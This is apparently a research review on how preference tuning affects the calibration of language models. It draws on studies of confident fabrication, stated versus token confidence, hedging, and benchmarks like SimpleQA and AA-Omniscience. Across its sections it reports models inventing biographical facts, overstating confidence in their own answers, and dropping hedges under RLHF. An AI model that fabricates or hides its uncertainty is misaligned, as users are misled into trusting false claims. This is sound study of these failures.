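Confident fabrication, a false claim made without any sign of doubt, is most visible when a user asks about someone who rarely appears in the model's training data. Lin and colleagues compare biographies of two actors, Marianne McAndrew, who is rare in their data, and Ji Sung, who is common. All their models wrote detailed and mostly correct accounts of Ji Sung. For McAndrew, the model with ordinary DPO still wrote a detailed biography, but many of its facts were wrong. The SFT model and the model whose preference tuning also rewarded accuracy both wrote fairly short ones. Two examples can illustrate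 the danger but can't show how common it is. In these examples, ordinary DPO seems to have taught the model to write in detail whether or not it could get the facts right.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation for this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. Some fine-tuning examples involve facts the base model did not learn in pretraining. The model can't connect these questions to their answers, but it can still reduce its training loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. When a user later asks about something unfamiliar, the model produces an answer of that kind. If the training answers were full of details, its answer will be full of made-up details.

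They tested this by changing only the answers to unfamiliar training questions. One version of Llama 2 7B was trained on the correct answers to all its TriviaQA questions, and it made more errors as the test questions became less familiar. A second version was trained to reply "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions, and it gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. A third version was trained on just as many "I don't know" replies, but they were attached to questions at random. It also declined to answer, but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. So refusals in the training data teach useful abstention only if they are attached to questions the model can't answer.

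In reinforcement learning, the reward plays the part of the training answers. For biographies, Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for each right claim and took away 3 for each wrong one. If a claim has probability p of being right, including it changes the expected reward by

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

which is positive only when p is above 0.6. A model that follows this reward should leave out any claim it has less than a 60% chance of getting right. A reward that simply favors detail has no such threshold, and it can pay for claims like the ones that DPO added in *FLAME*, of which about 30% were right.

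Checking every claim during training would be slow, so Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict the score. A reward model can also lack knowledge of a subject, and it may then give a made-up claim a high score. They trained one reward model on text by GPT-3.5, which contained true facts that Llama 2 didn't know. Because unfamiliar claims often scored well in that text, the reward model greatly overrated unfamiliar biographies. They trained another on biographies written by Llama 2, in which unfamiliar claims were mostly false, and this reward model learned to give such claims lower scores.

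The share of true claims in biographies was 47% after SFT, 53% after reinforcement learning with the first reward model and 64% with the suspicious one. For plots of books and films, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. Asked about the obscure puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog called Sam who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the suspicious reward made few claims. It replied only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets, and it was correct about the puppets.

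These reward models were meant to score accuracy. The reward models in ordinary RLHF score overall quality, so they might misjudge accuracy at least as easily, but Kang and colleagues didn't test one.

The closest evidence on obscure subjects from matched base and tuned models comes from short questions. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five such pairs, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 22,000 questions from TriviaQA and from PopQA, which covers subjects of varying popularity. They counted wrong answers with a token confidence of at least 95%. The base models each gave 38 to 104 such answers, and the tuned models each gave 560 to 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times. On PopQA, these errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages got between 10 and 10,000 views a month.

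The increase of up to 35 times overstates the change, because the tuned models also gave many more correct answers at that level of confidence. By the same counts, 10% to 26% of the tuned models' answers with at least 95% confidence were wrong, compared with 2.6% to 3.9% of the base models', which is still a serious loss of calibration. When Huang and colleagues sampled the tuned models' confident errors ten more times, the models kept giving the same invented answer in 68% of cases. If biographies behave the same way, an invented birthplace would get a high support share. It is unclear whether they do, because answering one question about a person is a different task from choosing what to write about them.

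### Abstention and length

Models could avoid fabrication by declining to write about people they don't know, but they seem to do this rarely. In the seven-model study, 6% of answers from one model, Mistral's 8x7B, had fewer than ten claims, and most of these were refusals. The study has no matching figure for a base model, so it can't show whether tuning made refusals more or less common.

Refusing to give a long answer also withholds facts the model knows. A model that is unsure of someone's birth year may well know their profession. *Only Say What You Know* found that abstaining led to large drops in overall scores on long answers for this reason. It is more useful for the model to answer but say less, as in the puppet example. Ordinary DPO instead made the *FLAME* models' answers longer, while training that rewarded only accuracy kept the biographies slightly shorter than after SFT.

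### What false claims can and can't reveal about calibration

A count of false claims measures calibration only if we know something about the confidence behind them. If we assume that the *FLAME* models never hedged and that readers fully believe every unhedged sentence, ECE is 0.47 for the base model, 0.55 after SFT and 0.58 after DPO. Under these assumptions, preference tuning harmed calibration a little and SFT harmed it more.

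The result could be different if calibration is measured by the model's own confidence, meaning how often fresh biographies repeat a claim. DPO added a net of about 12 claims to each biography, and about 30% of that increase was correct. If fresh biographies repeated those claims 30% of the time, the model would be perfectly calibrated on them, even though it wrote them without expressing doubt. If fresh biographies repeated them 80% of the time, the model would be overconfident by 50 points on a fifth of its claims, which would add about 10 points to its average overconfidence. The counts in *FLAME* are consistent with either case.

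For the same reason, halving the error rate doesn't prove that factuality tuning improves calibration. If a model were certain of everything before and after tuning, its ECE would halve along with its errors. But a model that started out well calibrated could become underconfident if its accuracy rose and its confidence didn't. *Think Through Uncertainty* trains for accuracy and calibration separately, because training for both at once made them interfere with each other.

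A brief search of preprints found no study of Olmo, Tulu, Llama or Qwen that measures claim-level calibration in long answers before and after preference tuning of the same model, though one may exist. Researchers could fill this gap with available materials, such as the staged releases of Olmo 2.

Part of the reason may be that base models are hard to test on long answers. Müller and colleagues left them out of their long-answer experiment because of "insufficient task comprehension". A base model asked for a biography may write one and then continue into another. Example biographies in the prompt help, but they also affect the answer's length and detail. In *FLAME*, the base model made 29 claims per biography and the DPO model made 60. A difference in ECE between two such sets could come from which claims each model made, even if both models would be equally well calibrated on the same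 claims.

The usual measures of confidence also make it hard to compare base and tuned models. P(true) and self-ratings require the model to follow an instruction about its own answer, which base models do poorly without examples. The support share doesn't require this, but a base model would score lower on it simply because its answers vary more in topic than a tuned model's.

Holding the claims fixed would avoid most of these problems. A researcher could take the claims from the tuned model's biographies, turn each into a question as Tian and colleagues did, and have both the base and the tuned model answer it 20 times with the same examples in the prompt. This would compare the models' confidence on the same facts. However, Bouchard and colleagues found it difficult to write good questions for single claims. The test would also measure only how the models answer direct questions, so it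 would miss any confidence that builds up from the text a model has already written.

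## Is a tuned model's stated confidence better calibrated than its probabilities?

A tuned model's stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than its probabilities, but not reliably. In 2023, several leading chat models were better calibrated when they stated a percentage than when researchers estimated their confidence from repeated answers. Later studies found that stated confidence is usually too high, and that which measure is better calibrated depends on how researchers ask for the percentage and where they read the probabilities. Most users never ask for a percentage and see only the wording of the answer, where chat models seldom express doubt, even when they are wrong.

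### The early case for asking

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five chat models trained with RLHF on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ and all 817 from TruthfulQA. Its simplest prompt asks for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. Another asks for four guesses with a probability for each, and the guess with the highest probability counts as the answer. Most of the companies behind the models didn't provide token probabilities, so the paper compared the stated probabilities with sampling confidence from ten answers instead.

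Each cell in the table gives the ECE for sampling confidence, for a percentage stated with one guess, and for a percentage stated with four guesses. (The paper describes the error it averages as "(squared)", so the figures may not be comparable with ECEs from other studies.)

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
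| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

Asking for one guess and a percentage beat sampling in 12 of the 15 comparisons, but on average it lowered the ECE only from 0.254 to 0.220. Asking for four guesses lowered it to 0.134. So most of the gain came from making the model list alternatives, which share the probability and lower the model's confidence in its top guess.

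The sampling baseline was also somewhat weak. The share of the most common answer among ten samples tends to be higher than the model's actual probability of giving that answer, although doubling the number of samples for ChatGPT made no meaningful difference. For the Claude models, the default settings excluded unlikely tokens, which makes repeated answers agree more often.

Stated percentages with a lower ECE weren't always better at picking out errors. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, asking for one guess halved the ECE. But after the researchers rescaled both kinds of confidence to fit the data, the stated percentages had a worse Brier score (0.186) than sampling (0.156).

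All five models are several generations old. The study also compared each chat model's stated confidence with that model's own sampling confidence, not with a base model's, so it can't show that asking for a percentage restores all the calibration lost in tuning.

### Later tests

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and Llama 2 on mostly reasoning tasks, including arithmetic, common sense and law. The models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. On GSM8K, accuracy was far below stated confidence at every level. Methods that used the models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522, but neither figure is much above chance.

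The two studies are consistent, since a stated confidence near 90% can be well calibrated on easy trivia and badly overconfident on hard arithmetic. But they show that the early success may not extend beyond factual recall. Stated percentages also did poorly in Müller and colleagues' tests on long scientific answers, and GPT-5.4's stated percentages did poorly on SimpleQA.

A more basic problem is that "the model's probabilities" can mean different things. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave Tian and colleagues' one-guess prompt to five open tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They kept each answer and its stated percentage fixed and measured the answer's token confidence twice, once directly after the bare question and once inside the original prompt, where the model had written the answer.

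For the same answers, average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 inside the prompt. Confidence after the bare question was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, while confidence inside the prompt was above accuracy in all 20. Most of the difference came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Without that instruction, a chat model would probably write a full sentence, so a bare name is an unlikely reply.

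Stated confidence was worse calibrated on average, with an ECE of 0.433, compared with about 0.31 for token confidence measured either after the bare question or inside the prompt. But in 8 of the 20 combinations, which measure was better calibrated depended on where token confidence was measured. The effect of location on discrimination was more consistent. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70, higher than token confidence after the bare question (0.57) but lower than token confidence inside the prompt (0.76). A study could therefore find either measure better using the same models and answers.

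### Confidence in an answer already given

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed tuned models a question and an answer in two ways. In one, the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just written it, and the user then asked how confident the model was. In the other, the user's message contained both the question and the answer. They asked for confidence as P(true), as a percentage, or as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

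The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The table gives averages over the six Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. The middle columns show how much confidence and ECE rose on open-ended MMLU, which lists no answer options. The last column comes from the multiple-choice version, where the models rated every option in turn.

| How the researchers asked | Extra confidence in "own" answer, open-ended | Extra ECE, open-ended | ECE with options: base model / tuned, "own" answer / tuned, user's answer |
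|---|---|---|---|
| P(true) | 7.5 points | 6.3 points | 0.096 / 0.288 / 0.190 |
| Percentage | 16.5 points | 14.8 points | 0.393 / 0.608 / 0.429 |
| Phrase | 19.6 points | 18.1 points | 0.340 / 0.501 / 0.240 |

The effect varies a lot. When confidence was stated as a percentage on the open-ended questions, the effect was 30 points for Llama 3.1 8B but 3 for the 70B version. GPT-5.2, tested on multiple choice, gave its "own" answers 8 to 22 points more confidence. The effect is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right.

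In the multiple-choice test, the researchers placed each of the four options in the model's turn of the conversation, so its "own" answers included options it would never have chosen. Its confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on how they asked. Placing an answer in the model's turn can therefore raise its confidence even when it didn't produce the answer. The wording may also contribute, since the prompts for percentages and phrases asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

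Confidence measured after a model has written its answer therefore reflects both how likely the model rates the answer to be correct and how much its rating rises because the answer is in its own turn. This complicates comparisons with base models, which have no assistant turn. On multiple choice, the tuned models' stated percentages had an ECE about 0.21 higher than the base models', and moving the answer into the user's message removed over four-fifths of that difference. When confidence was measured with P(true), moving the answer removed about half of the difference between tuned and base models.

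Presenting an answer as the user's instead of the model's own doesn't necessarily make the model better at spotting errors. On open-ended questions, the extra ECE when the answer is the model's own is nearly as large as the extra confidence. This would happen if presenting answers as the user's lowered an overconfident model's confidence in all of them. Multiple choice showed some sign of a real benefit, where one cluster of wrong options got close to zero confidence as the user's answers but up to 60% as the model's own.

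Kim and Kang's results suggest that stated confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct once that answer has been written. They replaced the model's guess with another answer and let the model write only the probability. Stated confidence barely distinguished the correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and it tended to be higher for the model's own wrong answers.

The same bias could affect ratings of claims in a biography if the biography is still in the conversation. A safer test would present each claim in a new conversation without attributing it to the model. Xiong and colleagues do something similar for short answers with their "self-probing" prompt, which they use in a separate chat to ask how likely a "possible answer" is to be correct.

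### How often do models hedge, and does it help?

Outside experiments, models express doubt mainly through hedges, such as "probably" or "I think". Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models on 284 MMLU questions. With a plain prompt, only 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When prompted for such expressions, the models used more phrases of certainty than of doubt. Only 53% of the answers marked as certain were right, but the wording still carried some information, since just 32% of the doubtful answers were right.

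Readers treat an unhedged answer as a confident one. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people in the United States saw hard questions about capital cities and the opening words of a model's reply. They chose to rely on the model nearly 90% of the time when the reply expressed certainty, and just as often when it was a plain statement. When it expressed doubt, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time.

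Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared hedges with the model's own confidence instead of with the truth. Their faithfulness score for a reply with N claims is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\bigl|\,d_i - p_i\,\bigr|$$

where d_i is the probability a reader would give claim i judging only by how the reply words it, and p_i is the share of fresh answers that don't contradict the claim. Suppose six of ten sampled answers give Canberra as Australia's capital and the rest name other cities. The flat statement "It's Canberra" scores 0.6. "It's probably Canberra" scores 0.95 if readers take it to mean 65%. But a model that says Sydney every time and never hedges scores a perfect 1, so faithful wording doesn't imply calibration.

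To compare models, Yona and colleagues average the score so that every level of confidence counts equally, which gives a model that never hedges about 0.5. The five Gemini and GPT models they tested never hedged with a plain prompt, so they scored 0.52 to 0.57. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but most scores stayed below 0.6. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and failed to hedge inconsistent ones.

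*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, including some base models and successive stages of Tulu 3, an open model. If preference tuning removed useful hedges, faithfulness should fall after DPO, the preference-tuning stage. With a plain prompt, Tulu 3 8B scored 0.40 after SFT, 0.40 after DPO and 0.38 at the end of training. The tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.51 and 0.52, slightly above the base versions' 0.45 and 0.47. Since a model can reach 0.5 by never hedging, that small rise doesn't mean tuning taught the models to express doubt.

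However, another figure from the same study suggests that preference tuning can weaken the link between a model's wording and its confidence. For Tulu 3 8B, the correlation between how decisive the answers sounded and how confident the model was fell from 0.40 after SFT to −0.08 after DPO. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.65 in the base model and −0.09 in the tuned one, while Qwen2.5 7B had almost none before or after tuning. These results are among the few that separate DPO from SFT, but they compare averages for whole datasets, so they can't show whether the models hedged the right answers within each dataset.

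Recent models sometimes hedge. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, put 142 factual questions to five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, in prompts that didn't mention uncertainty. On complete questions, the models hedged 22.3% of their wrong answers and 8.2% of their right ones. The researchers also removed a key detail from each question, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" For about a third of these incomplete questions, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, up from 39.1%, but hedged only 27.3% of those errors, not significantly more than before. Across both versions, hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

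A model's choice of hedge says even less about its confidence than whether it hedges at all. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently, so Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, averaged each model's sampling confidence over the sentences that contained a given phrase. In all 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, different phrases had similar averages, and the same phrase could indicate different levels of confidence on different tasks. The ranking of phrases appeared stable across tasks largely because "no hedge" was one of the categories. Without it, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

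### Do raters and reward models penalize hedges?

Zhou and colleagues examined whether training caused the missing hedges. When prompted to express their confidence, the base and SFT models they tested used more phrases of doubt than of certainty, while the models trained with RLHF used more phrases of certainty. The comparison covers Llama 2 and three versions of GPT-3, which may differ in more than the last stage of training.

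They then tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities, with replies that used different phrases. Plain statements got an average score of 4.03, phrases of certainty 0.82 and phrases of doubt −1.86. A model trained against these scores would learn to leave out both kinds of phrase, but doubt most of all. (Some reward models also favor high stated percentages, according to *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*.)

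The pattern is much milder in the preference data behind that reward model. Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. So the raters leaned towards plain statements over expressions of either doubt or certainty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people are biased against expressions of uncertainty.

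The data don't quite support that conclusion, because the counts don't control for whether the answers were correct. In the same paper's tests, hedged answers were wrong more often than confident ones. Raters may therefore have rejected some hedged answers for being wrong or unhelpful, not for being hedged. Also, one of the four datasets consists of synthetic comparisons. A cleaner test would show raters the same answer with and without a hedge, using both correct and wrong answers. But whatever the raters' reasons, training can discourage hedging if hedged answers lose more often.

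### Why a calibrated number may not lead to a hedge

A model can give well-calibrated percentages when asked and still write a biography without a single hedge, because these are separate tasks. Suppose a model assigns a 50% probability to 1931 as the birth year of Mara Lindqvist, the invented chemist. If a user asks how likely 1931 is, a good reply is 50%. If the user asks for a biography, the model has to write one year, and half the time it will write "born in 1931". A user who sees only one biography can't see the uncertainty, because it shows up only across many.

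A model writing a biography would have to put a word like "probably" or "around" near a date to express doubt about it. How likely it is to do so depends on how biographies are usually written and on which answers training rewarded. Encyclopedia articles mostly state dates without hedging, because their writers have looked them up. A model that imitates the style will do the same, whether or not it knows the date. Preference tuning can reinforce this habit if hedged answers tend to lose comparisons, but that need not change how the model replies when asked directly how confident it is.

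Calibration scores for stated percentages don't detect the problem either, because they don't measure the wording of the answer. Yet Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that users rely on what a model says and does. *I-CALM* (2026) also points to evidence that models may not use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer or abstain.

The question-answering systems in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) had well-calibrated numerical confidence, with an ECE of about 0.01 to 0.05. But the version that used a Qwen model to write the answers put no confidence phrase in 67% of them, and only 58.7% of those were right. The phrases it did use were informative, and it was right 79.9% of the time when it sounded confident and 28.3% when it said it was unsure. These are purpose-built systems rather than ordinary chat models, but they show that a system can have well-calibrated numerical confidence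 and still fail to express doubt in its text.

Developers can train how a model words its confidence separately from how likely it is to give each answer. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on their own sampled answers with suitable hedges added. The models learned to hedge more faithfully on short questions without changing how often they gave each answer. Biographies are harder, because a hedge on every doubtful claim would make them tedious to read. A model could instead leave out the least certain details and hedge only the doubtful claims that matter.

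## How well calibrated are successive chat models on short factual questions?

Chat models have become more accurate on short factual questions since 2024, and some of the newest are much better at declining when they don't know the answer. It is less clear whether their confidence has become better calibrated, because developers rarely report calibration and the ranking of models in independent tests depends on how researchers measure confidence. Even a clear trend would be weak evidence about the effect of preference tuning, because so much else changes between releases.

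### SimpleQA

The series starts with SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), hired trainers wrote 4,326 questions, each with one answer that shouldn't change over time. A second trainer answered every question independently, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two agreed. A third trainer answered 1,000 of them and agreed 94.4% of the time. After reading the disagreements, OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the questions are faulty.

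In SimpleQA, a language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply is correct if it contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge, so "probably Sydney" gets the same grade as "Sydney". Other replies, such as "I don't know", count as not attempted.

In 2024, OpenAI tested calibration in two ways. It first asked each model for its best guess and its confidence as a percentage. GPT-4o, o1-preview (an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering) and their small versions all overstated their confidence, the small versions more than the large ones, though answers given with higher confidence were more accurate. OpenAI then asked the same questions 100 times each and compared how frequently answers appeared with how often they were correct. The two rates were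 roughly equal for o1-preview, so it looked well calibrated by this measure despite looking overconfident by the first.

The good result for o1-preview may slightly overstate its calibration. OpenAI grouped the repeated answers by matching strings, which lowers the measured confidence of any model that varies its wording, and this can hide some overconfidence.

The choice of questions works in the other direction, at least for GPT-4o. Most questions could enter the set only if GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had answered them incorrectly. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated at 70% confidence on ordinary trivia. If the test writers keep mostly questions that it got wrong, its accuracy on them will be well below 70%, but its confidence need not fall, so it will look overconfident. Later models weren't used to select the questions, so they may look better calibrated than GPT-4o on SimpleQA even if they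 aren't, although many of the same questions are probably hard for them too.

### Five commercial models in 2026

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published results for five commercial models on SimpleQA, PopQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions from many fields. Each cell in the table gives a model's accuracy, its ECE with stated confidence and its ECE with held-out sampling confidence.

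| Model | SimpleQA | HLE | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.336 / 0.515 / 0.179 | 0.101 / 0.680 / 0.452 | 0.399 / 0.376 / 0.261 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.482 / 0.203 / 0.345 | 0.205 / 0.456 / 0.440 | 0.505 / 0.277 / 0.389 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.609 / 0.377 / 0.172 | 0.151 / 0.792 / 0.523 | 0.508 / 0.459 / 0.307 |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 0.229 / 0.606 / 0.349 | 0.069 / 0.732 / 0.584 | 0.409 / 0.431 / 0.302 |
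| Mistral Large | 0.260 / 0.602 / 0.512 | 0.053 / 0.814 / 0.675 | 0.389 / 0.472 / 0.474 |

On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 is the best calibrated of the five models by stated percentages, with less than half the error of GPT-5.4. When confidence is measured by sampling instead, GPT-5.4's error is about half of Claude's. Claude tended to repeat the same answer across samples, so its sampling confidence averaged 0.835, but it was right on only 48% of the questions. Its stated percentages were lower and closer to its accuracy. Sampling gave the lower error in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions are Claude on SimpleQA and PopQA, and Mistral on PopQA, where the difference is only about 0.001.

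Refusals may explain part of Claude's result. If a model replies "I don't know" in nearly every sample, a method that groups answers by meaning could count that reply as a wrong answer given with almost complete confidence. Sampling would then make a cautious model look badly overconfident, even if its stated percentages were sensible.

Differences in accuracy also make the ECEs hard to compare. Gemini's ECE on SimpleQA, based on stated confidence, is 0.377, below GPT-5.4's 0.515. But Gemini got 61% of the questions right, so even if it had always stated 100% confidence, its ECE would have been only 0.391. If the models erred only towards overconfidence, Gemini's average stated confidence was about 99%, compared with 85% for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Claude. By that standard, Gemini's percentages were the least informative of the three. Its average may be partly inflated because Wang and colleagues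 counted replies without a readable percentage as 100%.

The models weren't all scored on the same questions. Claude's PopQA figures come from 499 questions, while the other models' figures come from about 1,900 to 2,000.

### Lower confidence on hard questions

Confidence falls much less than accuracy when questions get harder. GPT-5.4's accuracy dropped from 34% on SimpleQA to 10% on HLE, while its average stated confidence, on the same assumption as before, dropped only from 85% to 78%.

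Some earlier reasoning models stated much lower confidence on HLE than their predecessors. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, tested four of OpenAI's. They used a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

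Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is never lower than the ECE with the same bins, and one study's RMS error isn't directly comparable with another's ECE. As a baseline, Han and colleagues also recalculated the error after replacing the model's percentages with random numbers from 0 to 100. The table includes GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as an easy test.

| Model | HLE accuracy | HLE average confidence | HLE error | HLE error with random confidence | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K average confidence | GSM8K error |
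|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 | 96.4% | 100% | 4 |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 | 96.2% | 100% | 4 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 | 96.9% | 99% | 3 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 | 96.7% | 84% | 24 |

(An RMS error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, but the HLE errors for o1, o3-mini and o4-mini are two or three points below that gap. They are probably slightly too low, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

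The calibration error on HLE fell from 83 for o1 to 34 for o3, but o3's confidence percentages did hardly better than random ones. They were spread almost evenly over the scale and were not strongly related to its accuracy within HLE. On GSM8K, where nearly every answer was right, o3 was underconfident and had by far the largest error of the four models. So o3 seems to have become less confident in general without getting much better at recognizing its mistakes. Lower confidence overall is enough to reduce the calibration error when most answers are wrong, as on HLE.

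The percentages carried some information, since o3's average confidence was 29 points lower on HLE than on GSM8K. They also changed easily with the prompt. When Han and colleagues also asked o3 to explain its confidence score, o3's error on GSM8K fell from 24 to 9, although o3 didn't give the explanation.

### LifeEval and reasoning models

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) built a test, LifeEval, that varies the difficulty and keeps everything else the same. Each question gives a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

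The true probability is known from official US life tables. For a guess k and a margin of r years, it is

$$P = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

where S_i is the chance that such a person lives to age i, and q_i is the chance that someone who has reached age i dies at that age. This avoids grading errors, and each single reply can be compared with a probability instead of a right-or-wrong outcome.

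The 11 models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect in people. When a guess had to be within one year of the correct answer, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being that close. When the margin was 20 years, stated confidence was 80.5% and the actual chance was 92.0%.

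The five reasoning models in the study, including o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were far better calibrated than the six other chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. The two groups' guesses were almost equally good, with average true probabilities of 54.2% and 52.8%, so accuracy can't explain the difference. The average correlation between confidence and true probability was 0.94 in the reasoning models and 0.48 in the others. In the most extreme case, Claude Haiku 3, overconfidence rose by almost 10 points when a question got 10 points harder, which means that the model hardly adjusted its confidence.

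This is good evidence that reasoning models can adjust stated confidence to difficulty, but LifeEval is an unusually favorable test for them. A model can use general knowledge about mortality to work out the chance that an 80-year-old dies within a certain range of ages, but it can't work out in the same way whether it has remembered a chemist's birth year correctly. On HLE, o1 also reasoned before answering, but its average confidence was 93% and only 8% of its answers were right.

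The reasoning and non-reasoning models differ in other ways too. Some of the non-reasoning models are small or old, and their developers trained them on different data. Michael and colleagues also told all the models to think step by step on LifeEval, so the comparison is between models specially trained to reason and models that were only instructed to.

### Declining to answer

Users can also benefit from a model that declines to answer when it is unsure. OpenAI's announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong, but it would rank higher on a leaderboard that counts only right answers because it got 24% right.

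When the models answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right 46% of the time and o4-mini 24%. If gpt-5-thinking-mini knew about as much as o4-mini and had declined questions at random, it would have lost about half of its right answers. Its overall accuracy was only two percentage points lower than o4-mini's, so it probably declined mostly questions it would have got wrong.

An abstention rate doesn't measure calibration. It shows how often the model's confidence fell below some threshold, but not where that threshold is. A model might decline to answer below 30% confidence or below 80%, and it could be badly calibrated in either case.

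### What the newest models show

The most current results come from AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The testing firm Artificial Analysis released it in November 2025. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines two main scores. For N questions, of which a model gets C right and W wrong, they come to

$$\text{Net score} = 100 \times \frac{C - W}{N}, \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{N - C}$$

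Declining to answer leaves the score unchanged, and a wrong answer lowers it by as much as a right answer raises it. The best strategy is therefore to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%.

The second score, which Artificial Analysis calls a hallucination rate, covers only the questions a model failed to get right. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part, so it differs from the share of all the model's answers that are wrong. A model can get a very low rate by refusing nearly everything. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

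One can estimate what each model did from the two scores and the accuracy figures. The numbers in this table are calculated from rounded scores, so they may be off by about a point. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, and its results aren't comparable with those from version 1.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
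|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |

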